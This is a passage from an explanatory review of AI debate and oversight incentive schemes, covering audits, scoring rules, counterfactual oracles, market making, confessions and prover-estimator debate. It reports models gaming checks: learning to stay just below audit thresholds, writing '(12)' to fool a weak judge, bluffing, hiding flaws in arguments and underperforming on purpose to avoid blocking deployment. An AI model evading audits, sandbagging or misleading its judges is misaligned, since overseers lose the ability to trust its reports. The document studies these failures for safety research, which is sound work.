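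When debaters speak in turn, the best rule makes the winning reply depend on what the first debater showed. If the first debater shows aspect 1, the second wins only by showing aspect 2. If the first shows aspect 3, the second wins only by showing aspect 4. Aspects 1 and 3 are equally good evidence, but neither is an adequate reply to the other. A debater who replies to aspect 1 with aspect 3 in effect admits that aspect 2 favours the opponent, so showing aspect 3 gives the listener more information as a reply than it would alone.

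People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine debating which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could reply with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday was the better reply. Favouring one of two equally good reports helps the listener under a suitable rule, though it may look like a mistake in reasoning.

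The mistakes disappear if the debaters can do more than show evidence for their own side. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's alternatives, the first debater names three aspects that it says are in its favour, and the second wins only by proving that one of them isn't. If the first debater is right, its opponent has nothing to refute, but if it is wrong, at least one of the three claims must be false, and the opponent knows which. The listener never has to check more than one aspect.

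This is close to debate between a proposer and a critic, and it shows how much a critic can achieve when it knows every flaw and can prove each one. Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a model by Lipman and Seppi (1995) in which a limited ability to prove things is enough because false claims are severely punished. There, the listener can believe one party unless the other refutes it. Neither result applies easily to a critic that can persuade the judge of flaws that don't exist.

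Speaking in turn has advantages in other models too. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), the first speaker's report determines how much the second has to prove, and the resulting decision is efficient even if the speakers can collude. But *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* finds that a court makes worse decisions when one side can cross-examine the other without safeguards. Cross-examination reduces mistakes in favour of the party being questioned but adds mistakes in favour of the questioner, and it gives both sides less reason to gather evidence. This is a reason to be cautious about Hubinger's suggestion of using cross-examination to expose liars in AI debate.

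### Voting for the answer or the argument

A judge can vote for the answer that seems more likely to be true or for the debater that argued better, and these two rules can produce different winners. The 2018 instruction to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing" leaves some room for both.

Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being right. The debater defending B then exposes a false statement in the case for A, and the judge's confidence in A falls to 80%. If the judge picks the more likely answer, A still wins, and B's debater gets no reward for a valid objection. If the judge instead punishes the false statement by picking B, the verdict will be wrong in four out of five such debates, assuming the judge's probabilities are accurate.

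Voting by belief means the judge never knowingly rewards the less likely answer. But it gives debaters little reason to make improvements too small to change the verdict. Giving each debater the judge's final probability for their answer as a reward reduces this problem, since a debater who raises that probability from 10% to 20% would receive 0.2 instead of 0.1. However, debaters would still receive a large reward for defending what the judge already believes. Rewarding the change in the judge's belief would remove that advantage but favor answers the judge initially doubts. A true answer that the judge already considers 90% likely can gain at most 10 percentage points, whereas a false answer that starts at 10% could gain up to 90.

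Another problem is that when training goes well, the trust a debater earns from the judge can remove the debater's reason to keep behaving in the way that earned it. In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, Alice is supposed to divide her total into smaller counts that Bob can challenge. If a judge who votes by belief knows that Alice has usually been right, the judge will probably side with her even if she refuses to divide the total, so dividing it would only give Bob something to attack.

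A judge could instead accept every claim that the opponent leaves unanswered. This rewards debaters for making more claims than the opponent has time to answer, and for having the last word. Word limits on critiques restrict the first tactic but not the second. The judge could also rule against the first debater caught saying something false. In the prime-counting game, this rewards Alice for saying as little as possible, because she can only be caught in a false count if she gives one. This rule can also make a correct answer lose because of a minor slip.

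A better rule for this game would require Alice to support any claim Bob disputes. If she refuses, she loses. If she gives smaller counts, the verdict depends only on the one Bob challenges. The judge doesn't need to assess the original total or Alice's reputation.

The judge can apply the same idea to claims that nobody challenges. If a claim goes unchallenged with five turns left, the opponent apparently didn't expect to defeat it in five turns, which is some evidence that it is true. With no turns left, silence is not evidence, and the judge should believe only what is convincing without further support. Early in training, silence is weak evidence at any point, because the debaters haven't yet learned which claims they could defeat.

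Voting by belief and voting by argument can also lead to the same verdict. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a listener who understands how the debaters choose their arguments would want to follow the three-mistake rule even without committing to it. For example, when the first debater shows aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3, the listener should believe there is a 75% probability that the first is right. But the same game has another equilibrium, in which each debater shows the next aspect in its favour. The listener's beliefs again fit the debaters' behaviour, but the listener makes seven mistakes instead of three. A judge who only promises to vote for the more likely answer could end up in either equilibrium.

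## Paying for accuracy instead of the judge's verdict

To give debaters a reason to avoid errors that the judge can't see, a developer has to find out the truth in at least some cases and base part of the reward on it.

### Random audits

Suppose a developer later checks a random fraction p of debates against ground truth and deducts L from a debater's reward if its answer was false. If bluffing earns g more from the judge than admitting ignorance does, it stops being worthwhile when

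p × L > g

In the earlier example with one speaker, the judge accepted 80% of bluffs and "I don't know" earned nothing, so g was 0.8. If the developer audits one debate in twenty, L has to exceed 16 times the reward for winning. With an opponent, the judge accepted only 10% of bluffs, so a penalty just above twice the reward would be enough.

The penalty also falls on honest mistakes, and its size determines how sure a debater has to be before it answers. If L is 20, a wrong answer lowers the debater's reward by 1 on average. A debater with an 80% chance of persuading the judge gains by answering whenever it is more than 20% sure of being right. The developer would need to raise L to 64 to stop it from answering when it is less than 75% sure.

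The idea comes from economics. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) traces it to Townsend's 1979 work on loans, in which a lender must pay to verify what a borrower earned, and to Border and Sobel's 1987 work on people who under-report their wealth. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes two extremes: checking everyone, or checking very few people but threatening a huge penalty.

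In the formula, a 2% chance of losing 50 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 5. This may not be true in training, because a model learns from penalties it has received. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected penalty. A 2% chance of losing 50 halved a measure of how far the model exploited its reward, but raised its win rate only from 0.666 without audits to 0.672. The few outputs that received the penalty dominated each training update.

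### When the debater can predict the audit

The larger problem is that people can't check many of the questions they want oversight for. Suppose they can check 30% of the questions, and the developer audits a sixth of those, or 5% of the total. If the debater can't tell which questions are checkable, every bluff has a 5% chance of being audited, and a penalty above 16 still deters bluffing. If it can tell, the chance is one in six on the checkable questions and zero on the rest, where no penalty can deter it.

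Even an imperfect guess about which questions will be audited helps the debater. If it can identify questions with only a 0.5% chance of an audit, the penalty has to exceed 160 to deter bluffing on them. Deterrence depends on the probability of an audit given everything the debater can see, including the topic and whether the question looks like a test.

A model can learn to avoid audits without being told what triggers them. In one version of the experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the audits targeted outputs on which two automatic scores disagreed by more than a set threshold. After training, about 3.7% more outputs than expected had a disagreement just below that threshold, although the estimate is imprecise. Random audits gave the model no threshold to avoid and improved its win rate about as much per audit.

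An audit that depends on what the model reports has a similar weakness. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that lists the factors behind its decision and an auditor who looks hardest at the factors the model calls important. The model can avoid scrutiny by calling nothing important. The remedy is to check at some minimum rate, whatever the model reports.

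If the developer audits only the critic's objections, the safest choice for a critic that is free to agree with the proposer is never to object. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes sending a random share of unflagged answers to a judge, so that a critic can lose reward for missing an error. However, the judge may be wrong, and the audit won't catch errors that the judge misses.

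An audit can take little work when claims can be checked one at a time. In an experiment in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), checking one randomly chosen claim prevented bad approvals about as well as checking four. However, the claims were in a structured format designed for checking, which made them much easier to verify than a paragraph of free-form argument.

### Scoring a stated probability

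An audit treats an answer as true or false, but a debater is often unsure. A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for a stated probability so that the best report is the one the forecaster believes. The best known is the Brier score:

loss = (q − a)²

Here q is the reported probability, and a is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a system believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right:

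| Reported probability | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the system's belief is b, its average loss is b(1 − b) + (q − b)². Its report q affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals b. The squaring is needed to make honest reporting the best choice. If the loss were just the distance between q and a, a system with a belief of 70% would have an average loss of 0.42 if it reported 70% and 0.30 if it reported 100%, so it would do best to claim certainty.

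In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this rule to train a small language model to give an answer and a confidence. The Brier score alone would have been a poor reward, because the model could give an answer it knew was wrong, report 0% confidence and lose nothing. They therefore gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier loss. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, reported at 70% confidence, then scores 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% scores 0.

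The choice of scoring rule matters. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If Damani and colleagues had used it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have earned about −0.19 on average, less than a deliberate error reported with no confidence.

On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, ordinary training for correctness produced a model whose confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With the Brier term, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0% without it). The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of questions, where the gap was 21 points instead of 46. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that models can exploit some other combinations of the two rewards, in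 which the reward for correctness depends on the stated confidence.

The rule needs a value for a, which Damani and colleagues took from an answer key. If a developer uses the judge's verdict instead, the rule still works as designed, but the best report becomes the probability that the judge will accept the answer. A debater with a made-up answer that persuades the judge 80% of the time would then do best to report 80%, even if it is certain that the answer is wrong.

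### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

Waiting for the truth creates another problem if the AI's answer can affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives the example of an AI that forecasts stock prices. If people trade on its forecasts, it may be able to make them come true.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calculates how far this can distort a scoring rule meant to reward honesty. Suppose an event has a 70% probability, and publishing a forecast moves the probability a fifth of the way towards the forecast. Under the Brier score, the forecast with the best expected score is about 77%, because an event that is closer to certain is easier to predict. Chan then adds an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. A larger penalty moves the optimal forecast closer to 70%, but no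 finite penalty moves it all the way. Chan's solution is to pay a flat fee whatever the outcome and let the audit provide the whole incentive. But this requires an auditor who can recognise a misreport, and Chan admits that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the influence instead. An Oracle is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. In their design, someone asks it about something measurable, such as a share price in three months' time. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic program then waits for the real price and pays the Oracle according to a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, the Oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. The reward is

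R = I × S

where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. An answer written to manipulate its readers earns nothing, because the Oracle gets no reward in any case where it has readers. The best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it. They call this a counterfactual Oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction was published, a company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, publishing a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could do better by predicting 10.5, because the company would then earn exactly 10.5. The counterfactual Oracle instead learned to predict 6. Its error fell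 to zero when nobody read the predictions, but not when people did, so its users got an unmanipulated forecast that was wrong about the profits companies earned after it was published.

The design also needs a result that the program can measure without help. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The developer also mustn't ask another Oracle the same question when an answer is hidden, because the original Oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the other one's answer.

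This is hard to apply to debate because an argument is only useful if someone reads it. If the judge never sees the transcript, the developer can reward the debaters' answers but not their explanations. A suggestion in the discussion below *The “AI Debate” Debate* comes closer to rewarding arguments. The AI shows a person messages, and its reward depends on how well the person then does on randomly chosen prediction tasks. The predictions are scored against what would have happened if the person had never seen the messages, so the AI gains by informing the person and can't gain by changing the outcome. But once the person has read the messages, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The idea is therefore most practical for facts that the messages can't affect, such as the result of a finished experiment.

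Earlier work showed that someone who asks a single expert to predict the result of each possible action, and then acts on the predictions, can't always get the best action by rewarding the expert for accuracy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that using several competing predictors can overcome this problem, though the method still needs an outcome to score them against.

### Market making

In Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), the reward depends on a person's beliefs, so the design doesn't need ground truth. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a person will answer yes to a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the trader, then writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that estimate. The predictor revises its estimate and the trader tries again, until the estimates stop changing. Training rewards the predictor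 for being close to the final estimate and the trader for causing large changes.

For example, the question might be whether a bridge design is safe. The predictor starts at 60%. The trader cites a successful load test, the estimate rises to 80%, and the trader earns 0.20. The trader then points out that the test used too light a load, the estimate falls to 45%, and the trader earns another 0.35. If no further argument changes the estimate, it should have been 45% from the beginning. A predictor that has learned this will no longer react to the load test alone, so the trader gains nothing by citing the test without mentioning its flaw. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

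This could discourage misleading arguments that have a convincing rebuttal. But suppose the load in the test was heavy enough, the trader's objection was false, and the person can't be talked out of believing the objection. The predictor still earns the most by predicting 45%, because its reward depends on what the person will end up believing. Hubinger acknowledges that there may be equilibria in which false arguments convince people more than true ones.

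One advantage over debate is that the trader can use any argument for any position, whereas debaters usually defend only two. One disadvantage is that the trader must optimize only for its current message, because a trader that plans ahead can earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. Hubinger hopes that other safeguards, such as inspecting the models' internal reasoning, would prevent this.

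Another difficulty, raised in a comment below the post, is that market making can take many more steps than debate. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can refer to only two numbers. A debate needs only about ten steps, because the debaters can keep halving the list as in the prime-counting game. In market making, the person has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, so the trader has to go through the whole list. The trader could save time by citing the predictor's own estimates for each half, but the person would then have to trust estimates they can't check.

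*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the procedure on existing models without training them. The same model played both roles, and its own final judgement replaced a person's belief. On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, Qwen models' final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first answers. GPT models gained at most 2.7 points and lost a point on one set, and gpt-oss-20B became less accurate on four of the five. This suggests that hearing arguments can help some models reconsider. The experiment didn't test the incentives, because it never rewarded the trader for misleading anyone, and Gho and colleagues say they assumed good faith.

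### A separate report paid only for honesty

The designs so far try to make a single output both successful and honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes splitting these aims between two outputs. The model first answers the user and receives its normal reward. It is then asked for a "confession", in which it must list the instructions its answer should have followed, state whether the answer followed each one, and mention any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. Admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward it got by cheating and earn more by admitting it.

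OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher.

The reward model that grades confessions doesn't have the answer key, so a model could in principle deceive it too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they still expect honest confessions to earn more reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model earns more by cheating. When it confesses, a lie might again fool the grader 50% of the time, but the model can instead admit that it cheated and point to the exact line of code.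 If the grader recognises this as true more than half the time, honesty earns more.

The same condition, T > F, applies here to the confession instead of the answer. Confession training makes the condition more likely to hold by replacing a question that is hard to answer truthfully with an easy one.

One experiment supports this. OpenAI trained the model on tasks that required sentences of specific lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence so that the judge would accept it as twelve words long. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure.

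The method has limits:

- It reports bad behaviour without preventing it.
- A model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't know it made. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions. The results therefore say little about a model that is trying to hide something.
- On a test of deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to get worse with training. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay below a score that would prevent its deployment. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline.
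- A model may answer the questions on the form honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to honesty. When the model misbehaved, the main change Barak and colleagues saw was that it more often stated plainly that it had failed, instead of saying it was unsure. More careful reporting could produce the same change.

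A developer could ask debaters for similar reports. After a debate, a critic might have to say which of its objections it believed and what evidence it left out. The verdict should not depend on this report, because a critic that could lose by admitting a lie would have a reason to hide it. The debate itself could therefore still be dishonest. The developer would better understand what was going wrong, but would lose this information if it used the reports to punish the critic.

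### A critic paid by the answer key

All these designs must work with little or no ground truth. In a side experiment within their 2026 mathematics study, Kenton and colleagues tested a case where ground truth was plentiful. They kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using the answer key in two ways.

In one version, the critic acted as a judge and was rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other version, it was rewarded when the usual weaker judge reached the correct verdict. The critic therefore had to support correct solutions and refute wrong ones, and its reward rose only slowly.

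Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade, but they did not investigate further. To see how noise could have this effect, suppose a good critique raises the judge's chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 75%, and the reward is the average of eight independent votes. Randomness in the votes alone would make that average vary by about 16 percentage points from one debate to the next, so the critic would need many examples to learn from a 5-point improvement.

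The scores from the two versions can't be compared directly because the tasks differed. Still, the experiment suggests that honest advocacy is a separate skill. A critic that can tell a solution is wrong must also find the reason, explain it within a word limit, and convince a judge who knows less. Kenton and colleagues think this is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. If so, a critic in training may discover effective dishonest arguments before it becomes good at honest ones, even if honest ones would eventually earn as much reward.

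Rewarding correct verdicts also doesn't guarantee that the critic's arguments are honest. Suppose a solution is wrong because of a subtle error in its ninth step, which the judge can't follow. The critic could invent a simple error in the second step. The judge would then correctly reject the solution for a false reason, and the critic would receive the full reward. Kenton and colleagues did not examine the critiques from this experiment in detail, so whether this happened is unknown.

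## Paying for probabilities on the parts of an argument

A judge who can't check a whole argument may still be able to check one small piece of it. In recursive debate, one debater splits its claim into subclaims and the opponent picks one it thinks is false. The first debater defends that subclaim by splitting it again, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. Whoever is right about that last claim wins the debate. The prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues works this way. If every split produces ten subclaims, ten rounds can cover ten billion small claims, and the judge checks only one of them.

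Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe trying this at OpenAI with human debaters. They used short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often evaded a question by pretending not to understand it or by asking a new one. The researchers therefore divided the debate into rounds, in which both debaters support their positions with a few short claims and then object to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections.

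Under these rules, an argument stands unless the opponent can show a flaw in it. This favours a debater who can build an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that it has factors. Finding those factors with any published method would take far too much computing. The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors, picks some number X, and splits the claim in two:

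1. There is no factor smaller than X.
2. There is no factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but not which. If it could reliably tell, it could find the factors by repeating the process. So it has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range again, and almost every path ends at a small range with no factor in it. The judge checks that range, finds that the claim about it is true, and gives the win to the dishonest debater.

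Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind the quick test is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find a mistake in that proof is stronger evidence. They were more worried about the physics puzzles because, as far as they could tell, they could build a hard-to-detect argument of this kind for every question they had been studying.

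They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. It can then split each assertion in the same way. After two rounds, one claim in four is false, and after ten, one in 1,024.

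Suppose a false claim depends on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can locate it. The opponent has to pick a subclaim at random, so the dishonest debater wins nine times in ten. If the flaw is equally well hidden at the next level, the dishonest debater wins 99% of the time with two splits and 99.9% with three. An honest debater defending a true claim would win every time, so honesty still earns slightly more. But with six splits the difference is one debate in a million, which would almost never show up in training. The honest opponent also loses nearly every debate, even though it knows the claim is false.

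The judge could instead reject an argument whenever the opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere. A dishonest critic could then defeat any long honest argument by making the same claim. Honest arguments in the physics debates did get long. Barnes and Christiano show two that had around 30 parts each when less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a detail to side with the honest debater.

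### When the debaters can write out every step

The problem largely disappears if the argument is short enough to write out in full, as *doubly-efficient debate*, a protocol from 2024, requires. In Holland and colleagues' version, one debater works through a computation and, at each step, gives the probability of each possible result. The two debaters then jointly generate a random number that determines the result, so neither can rig it. The other debater can stop the process at any step where it thinks the probability is wrong, and the judge then checks only that step, by sampling it many times. If nobody objects, the judge accepts the final result.

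This takes the debaters a reasonable amount of time and the judge very little, but it requires a version of the argument whose steps a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version may be too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters then have to recursively explore a small part of the long argument, and the hidden flaw becomes a problem again.

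### Prover-estimator debate

Barnes and Christiano had already found that debaters need to be able to express uncertainty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the debater whose prediction is closer to the outcome wins, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used the logarithmic score, under which the honest 98% scores better on average. But when an argument has many steps and one hidden flaw, the two debaters give almost the same probability for any single step, so their scores hardly differ.

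In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which uses probabilities differently. The prover makes and defends an argument, like the proposer in other designs. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability p that the correct answer is yes.
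2. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. After each one, a trusted random draw marks the subclaim true or false with that probability, and the estimator can take the earlier draws into account.
4. A rule agreed in advance, such as "yes if every subclaim is true", turns the draws into an answer to the original question.
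5. The prover chooses one subclaim to argue about next. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new p, and they return to step 2.
6. After d splits, the judge checks the subclaim that remains.

Let s be 1 if the prover says that p is too low, −1 if it says too high, and 0 if it says about right. Let m be 1 if the draws produce a yes and 0 if they produce a no, and let j be the judge's answer in the same form. The prover receives:

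At the start: r^(d+1) if a random draw with probability p matches the prover's answer, and otherwise 0

After each split: r^k × s × (m − p)

At the end: s × (j − p)

The number k counts down from d to 1. The estimator receives the negative of each amount.

The judge's opinion is used only at the end. Earlier rewards depend on whether the estimator's probabilities for the parts of a claim agree with its probability for the whole. If the estimator says that a claim is 20% likely but its probabilities for the parts imply 70%, the prover can say that 20% is too low and gain 0.5 × r^k on average.

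The scheme sets r to ε(1 − ρ)/4, where ε and ρ describe how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If ε is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, r is 1/40, and each round is worth 40 times as much as the one before. An honest prover may lose small amounts while a dishonest estimator stays consistent. When the estimator finally contradicts itself or the judge, the prover wins back more than it has lost.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

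Suppose the prover says yes to a question whose correct answer is no. The answer would be yes only if ten subclaims were all true, but one of them is false and neither debater can tell which. The argument is split only once, and the judge then checks one subclaim.

The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It assumes that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be false. It therefore gives the first a probability of 9/10. If that one is drawn as true, it gives the second 8/9, and so on. If the first nine are all drawn as true, it gives the tenth a probability of 0. Exactly one subclaim is therefore always drawn as false, so the resulting answer is always no. This matches the estimator's probability of 0 for the main claim, and the prover gains nothing from splitting it.

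The order matters because if the estimator ignored the earlier draws and gave 90% ten times, all ten subclaims would come out true 35% of the time, and the prover could profit by saying that 0 was too low.

The prover now picks a subclaim for the judge. For simplicity, let the estimator's probability for it be the overall figure of 90%, whatever the draws were. The prover's possible rewards are:

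| Prover says 90% is | Subclaim true (9 in 10) | Subclaim false (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the estimator nor the prover can find the flaw, so the prover can't gain from the estimator's uncertainty. The prover also receives no starting reward, because the estimator gave the prover's answer a probability of 0. If the prover had answered no, it would have received r², or 1/1,600 when r is 1/40. In ordinary recursive debate, the same lie would have won nine times in ten.

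The advantage of honesty is small compared with the final reward, which can range from −0.9 to +0.9. A training algorithm might need a great many debates to detect it.

The result also depends on the estimator knowing as much as the prover. A prover that planted the flaw would know which subclaim was false, so it could send the judge straight there, say that 90% was too high, and receive a reward of 0.9. Using the same model in both roles makes such a difference in knowledge less likely but may not rule it out.

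### What the theorem promises

The designers prove two results about the prover's average reward. In both, n measures the size of the problem, and 1/n is the starting reward for an answer the estimator fully accepts.

If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, it can earn a reward of at least (1 − ε)/n on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does.

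**A dishonest prover can be limited to a smaller reward.** For any prover, some estimator limits its average reward to the share of questions it answers correctly, divided by n, plus a small error. A prover that is right 80% of the time would receive at most about 0.8/n.

Together, these results imply that when the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover's best strategy answers a fraction of more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. If ε is 0.01, that is more than 96%. The guarantee is an average, so the prover may still lie on a few questions.

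"Stable" means that small errors about the parts can't add up to a large error about the whole. If every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the main claim's probability must change by less than ρε. In the theorem, ρ is one half, so errors of up to 5 percentage points on the parts can change the main claim's probability by at most 2.5 points.

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true is far from stable. If the probability of each subclaim drops from 100% to 96%, the probability that all ten are true drops to 66%. If the argument needs only six of the ten, the same change makes almost no difference.

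An honest prover needs stability because a dishonest estimator could otherwise defend a large error about the main claim with only small errors about the subclaims. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and all ten are needed. The estimator can give the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, which makes it wrong by 100 points about the main claim but by only 10 about each subclaim. After another split of the same kind, the error falls to 1 point, so the prover's final reward shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. If only six of the ten subclaims are needed, the estimator has to assume that at least five are false to justify giving the main claim 0%, and its errors on the subclaims then average at least 50 points.

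The limit on a dishonest prover's reward holds even if the honest argument is unstable, so lying is still not profitable. But the honest prover may then not earn enough reward for the system to learn to give the correct answer. A developer could detect this, because the prover's average reward would stay below the level the theorem predicts for honest play.

The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims per split, that factor is about a million.

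### Are real arguments stable?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes stability a rule that the opponent can enforce, and goes back to rewarding a simple win. Its example is a claim about a statistical method that counts as true if most of the published papers on the method are correct and support the claim. Suppose the prover names two thirds of the papers as meeting that standard. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so the prover has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those it named. An opponent that picks a named paper at random therefore has at least a 25% chance of picking a false subclaim, even if it doesn't know which papers are bad.

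If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would reverse the majority. The opponent can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the prover loses immediately.

With three splits like the first one, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Running the debate 300 times would catch it about 99% of the time. If each split involved 99 papers, checking everything would require looking at about 970,000 final claims.

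These figures assume that the judge never misjudges a final claim. If the judge wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred, an honest prover would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 300 debates. The developer would have to compare loss rates instead. The honest prover would lose 1% of its debates and the dishonest one could keep its losses to around 2.5%, so telling them apart would take more debates.

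Some real arguments resemble the case with two thirds of the papers. Researchers who combine many studies often drop them one at a time to check whether any single study determines the conclusion. But a mathematical proof fails if one necessary step is wrong, and a prosecutor usually has to prove every element of a crime. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it would survive several flaws, or if a random search would probably find a flaw. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

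Extra evidence can make a fragile argument stable. If each step rests on several independent pieces of evidence and the majority decides, a mistake about one piece does little harm. For the ice cube puzzle, a debater could offer a calculation and the results of several experiments. But the judge needs to know that the evidence is independent. Ten papers that analyse the same faulty dataset are little better than one, and checking whether each paper analysed the data correctly won't reveal the problem.

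There is little experimental evidence about how common stability is. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses images of handwritten digits to test a different oversight method that relies on a similar assumption. The researchers selected 50 images that satisfied the assumption, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary images do. They also note that when the answer is a majority over many small checks, the judge could estimate it without help by sampling about as many checks as it would need with help. The same is true of the example with the papers if the judge can assess a paper directly. Debate becomes useful when each paper is too hard to assess directly and has to be split further.

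### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of up to several thousand words. Each debate was about the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover chose which one to pursue.

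Guan and Hou trained separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, as the prover and the estimator. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, which labelled claims true or false by a majority of several checks. They trained the estimator to minimise the Brier score of its probabilities against the oracle's labels. The prover's reward, also based on those labels, was higher when it found subclaims where the estimator was badly wrong and when its splits led to correct answers. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with the estimator updated in each and the prover in every fifth, so the prover had at most about 20 updates.

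Neither model clearly learned its role. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat, which suggests that training hardly changed it. Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, and saw similar fluctuations and prover rewards close to zero. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations.

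In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

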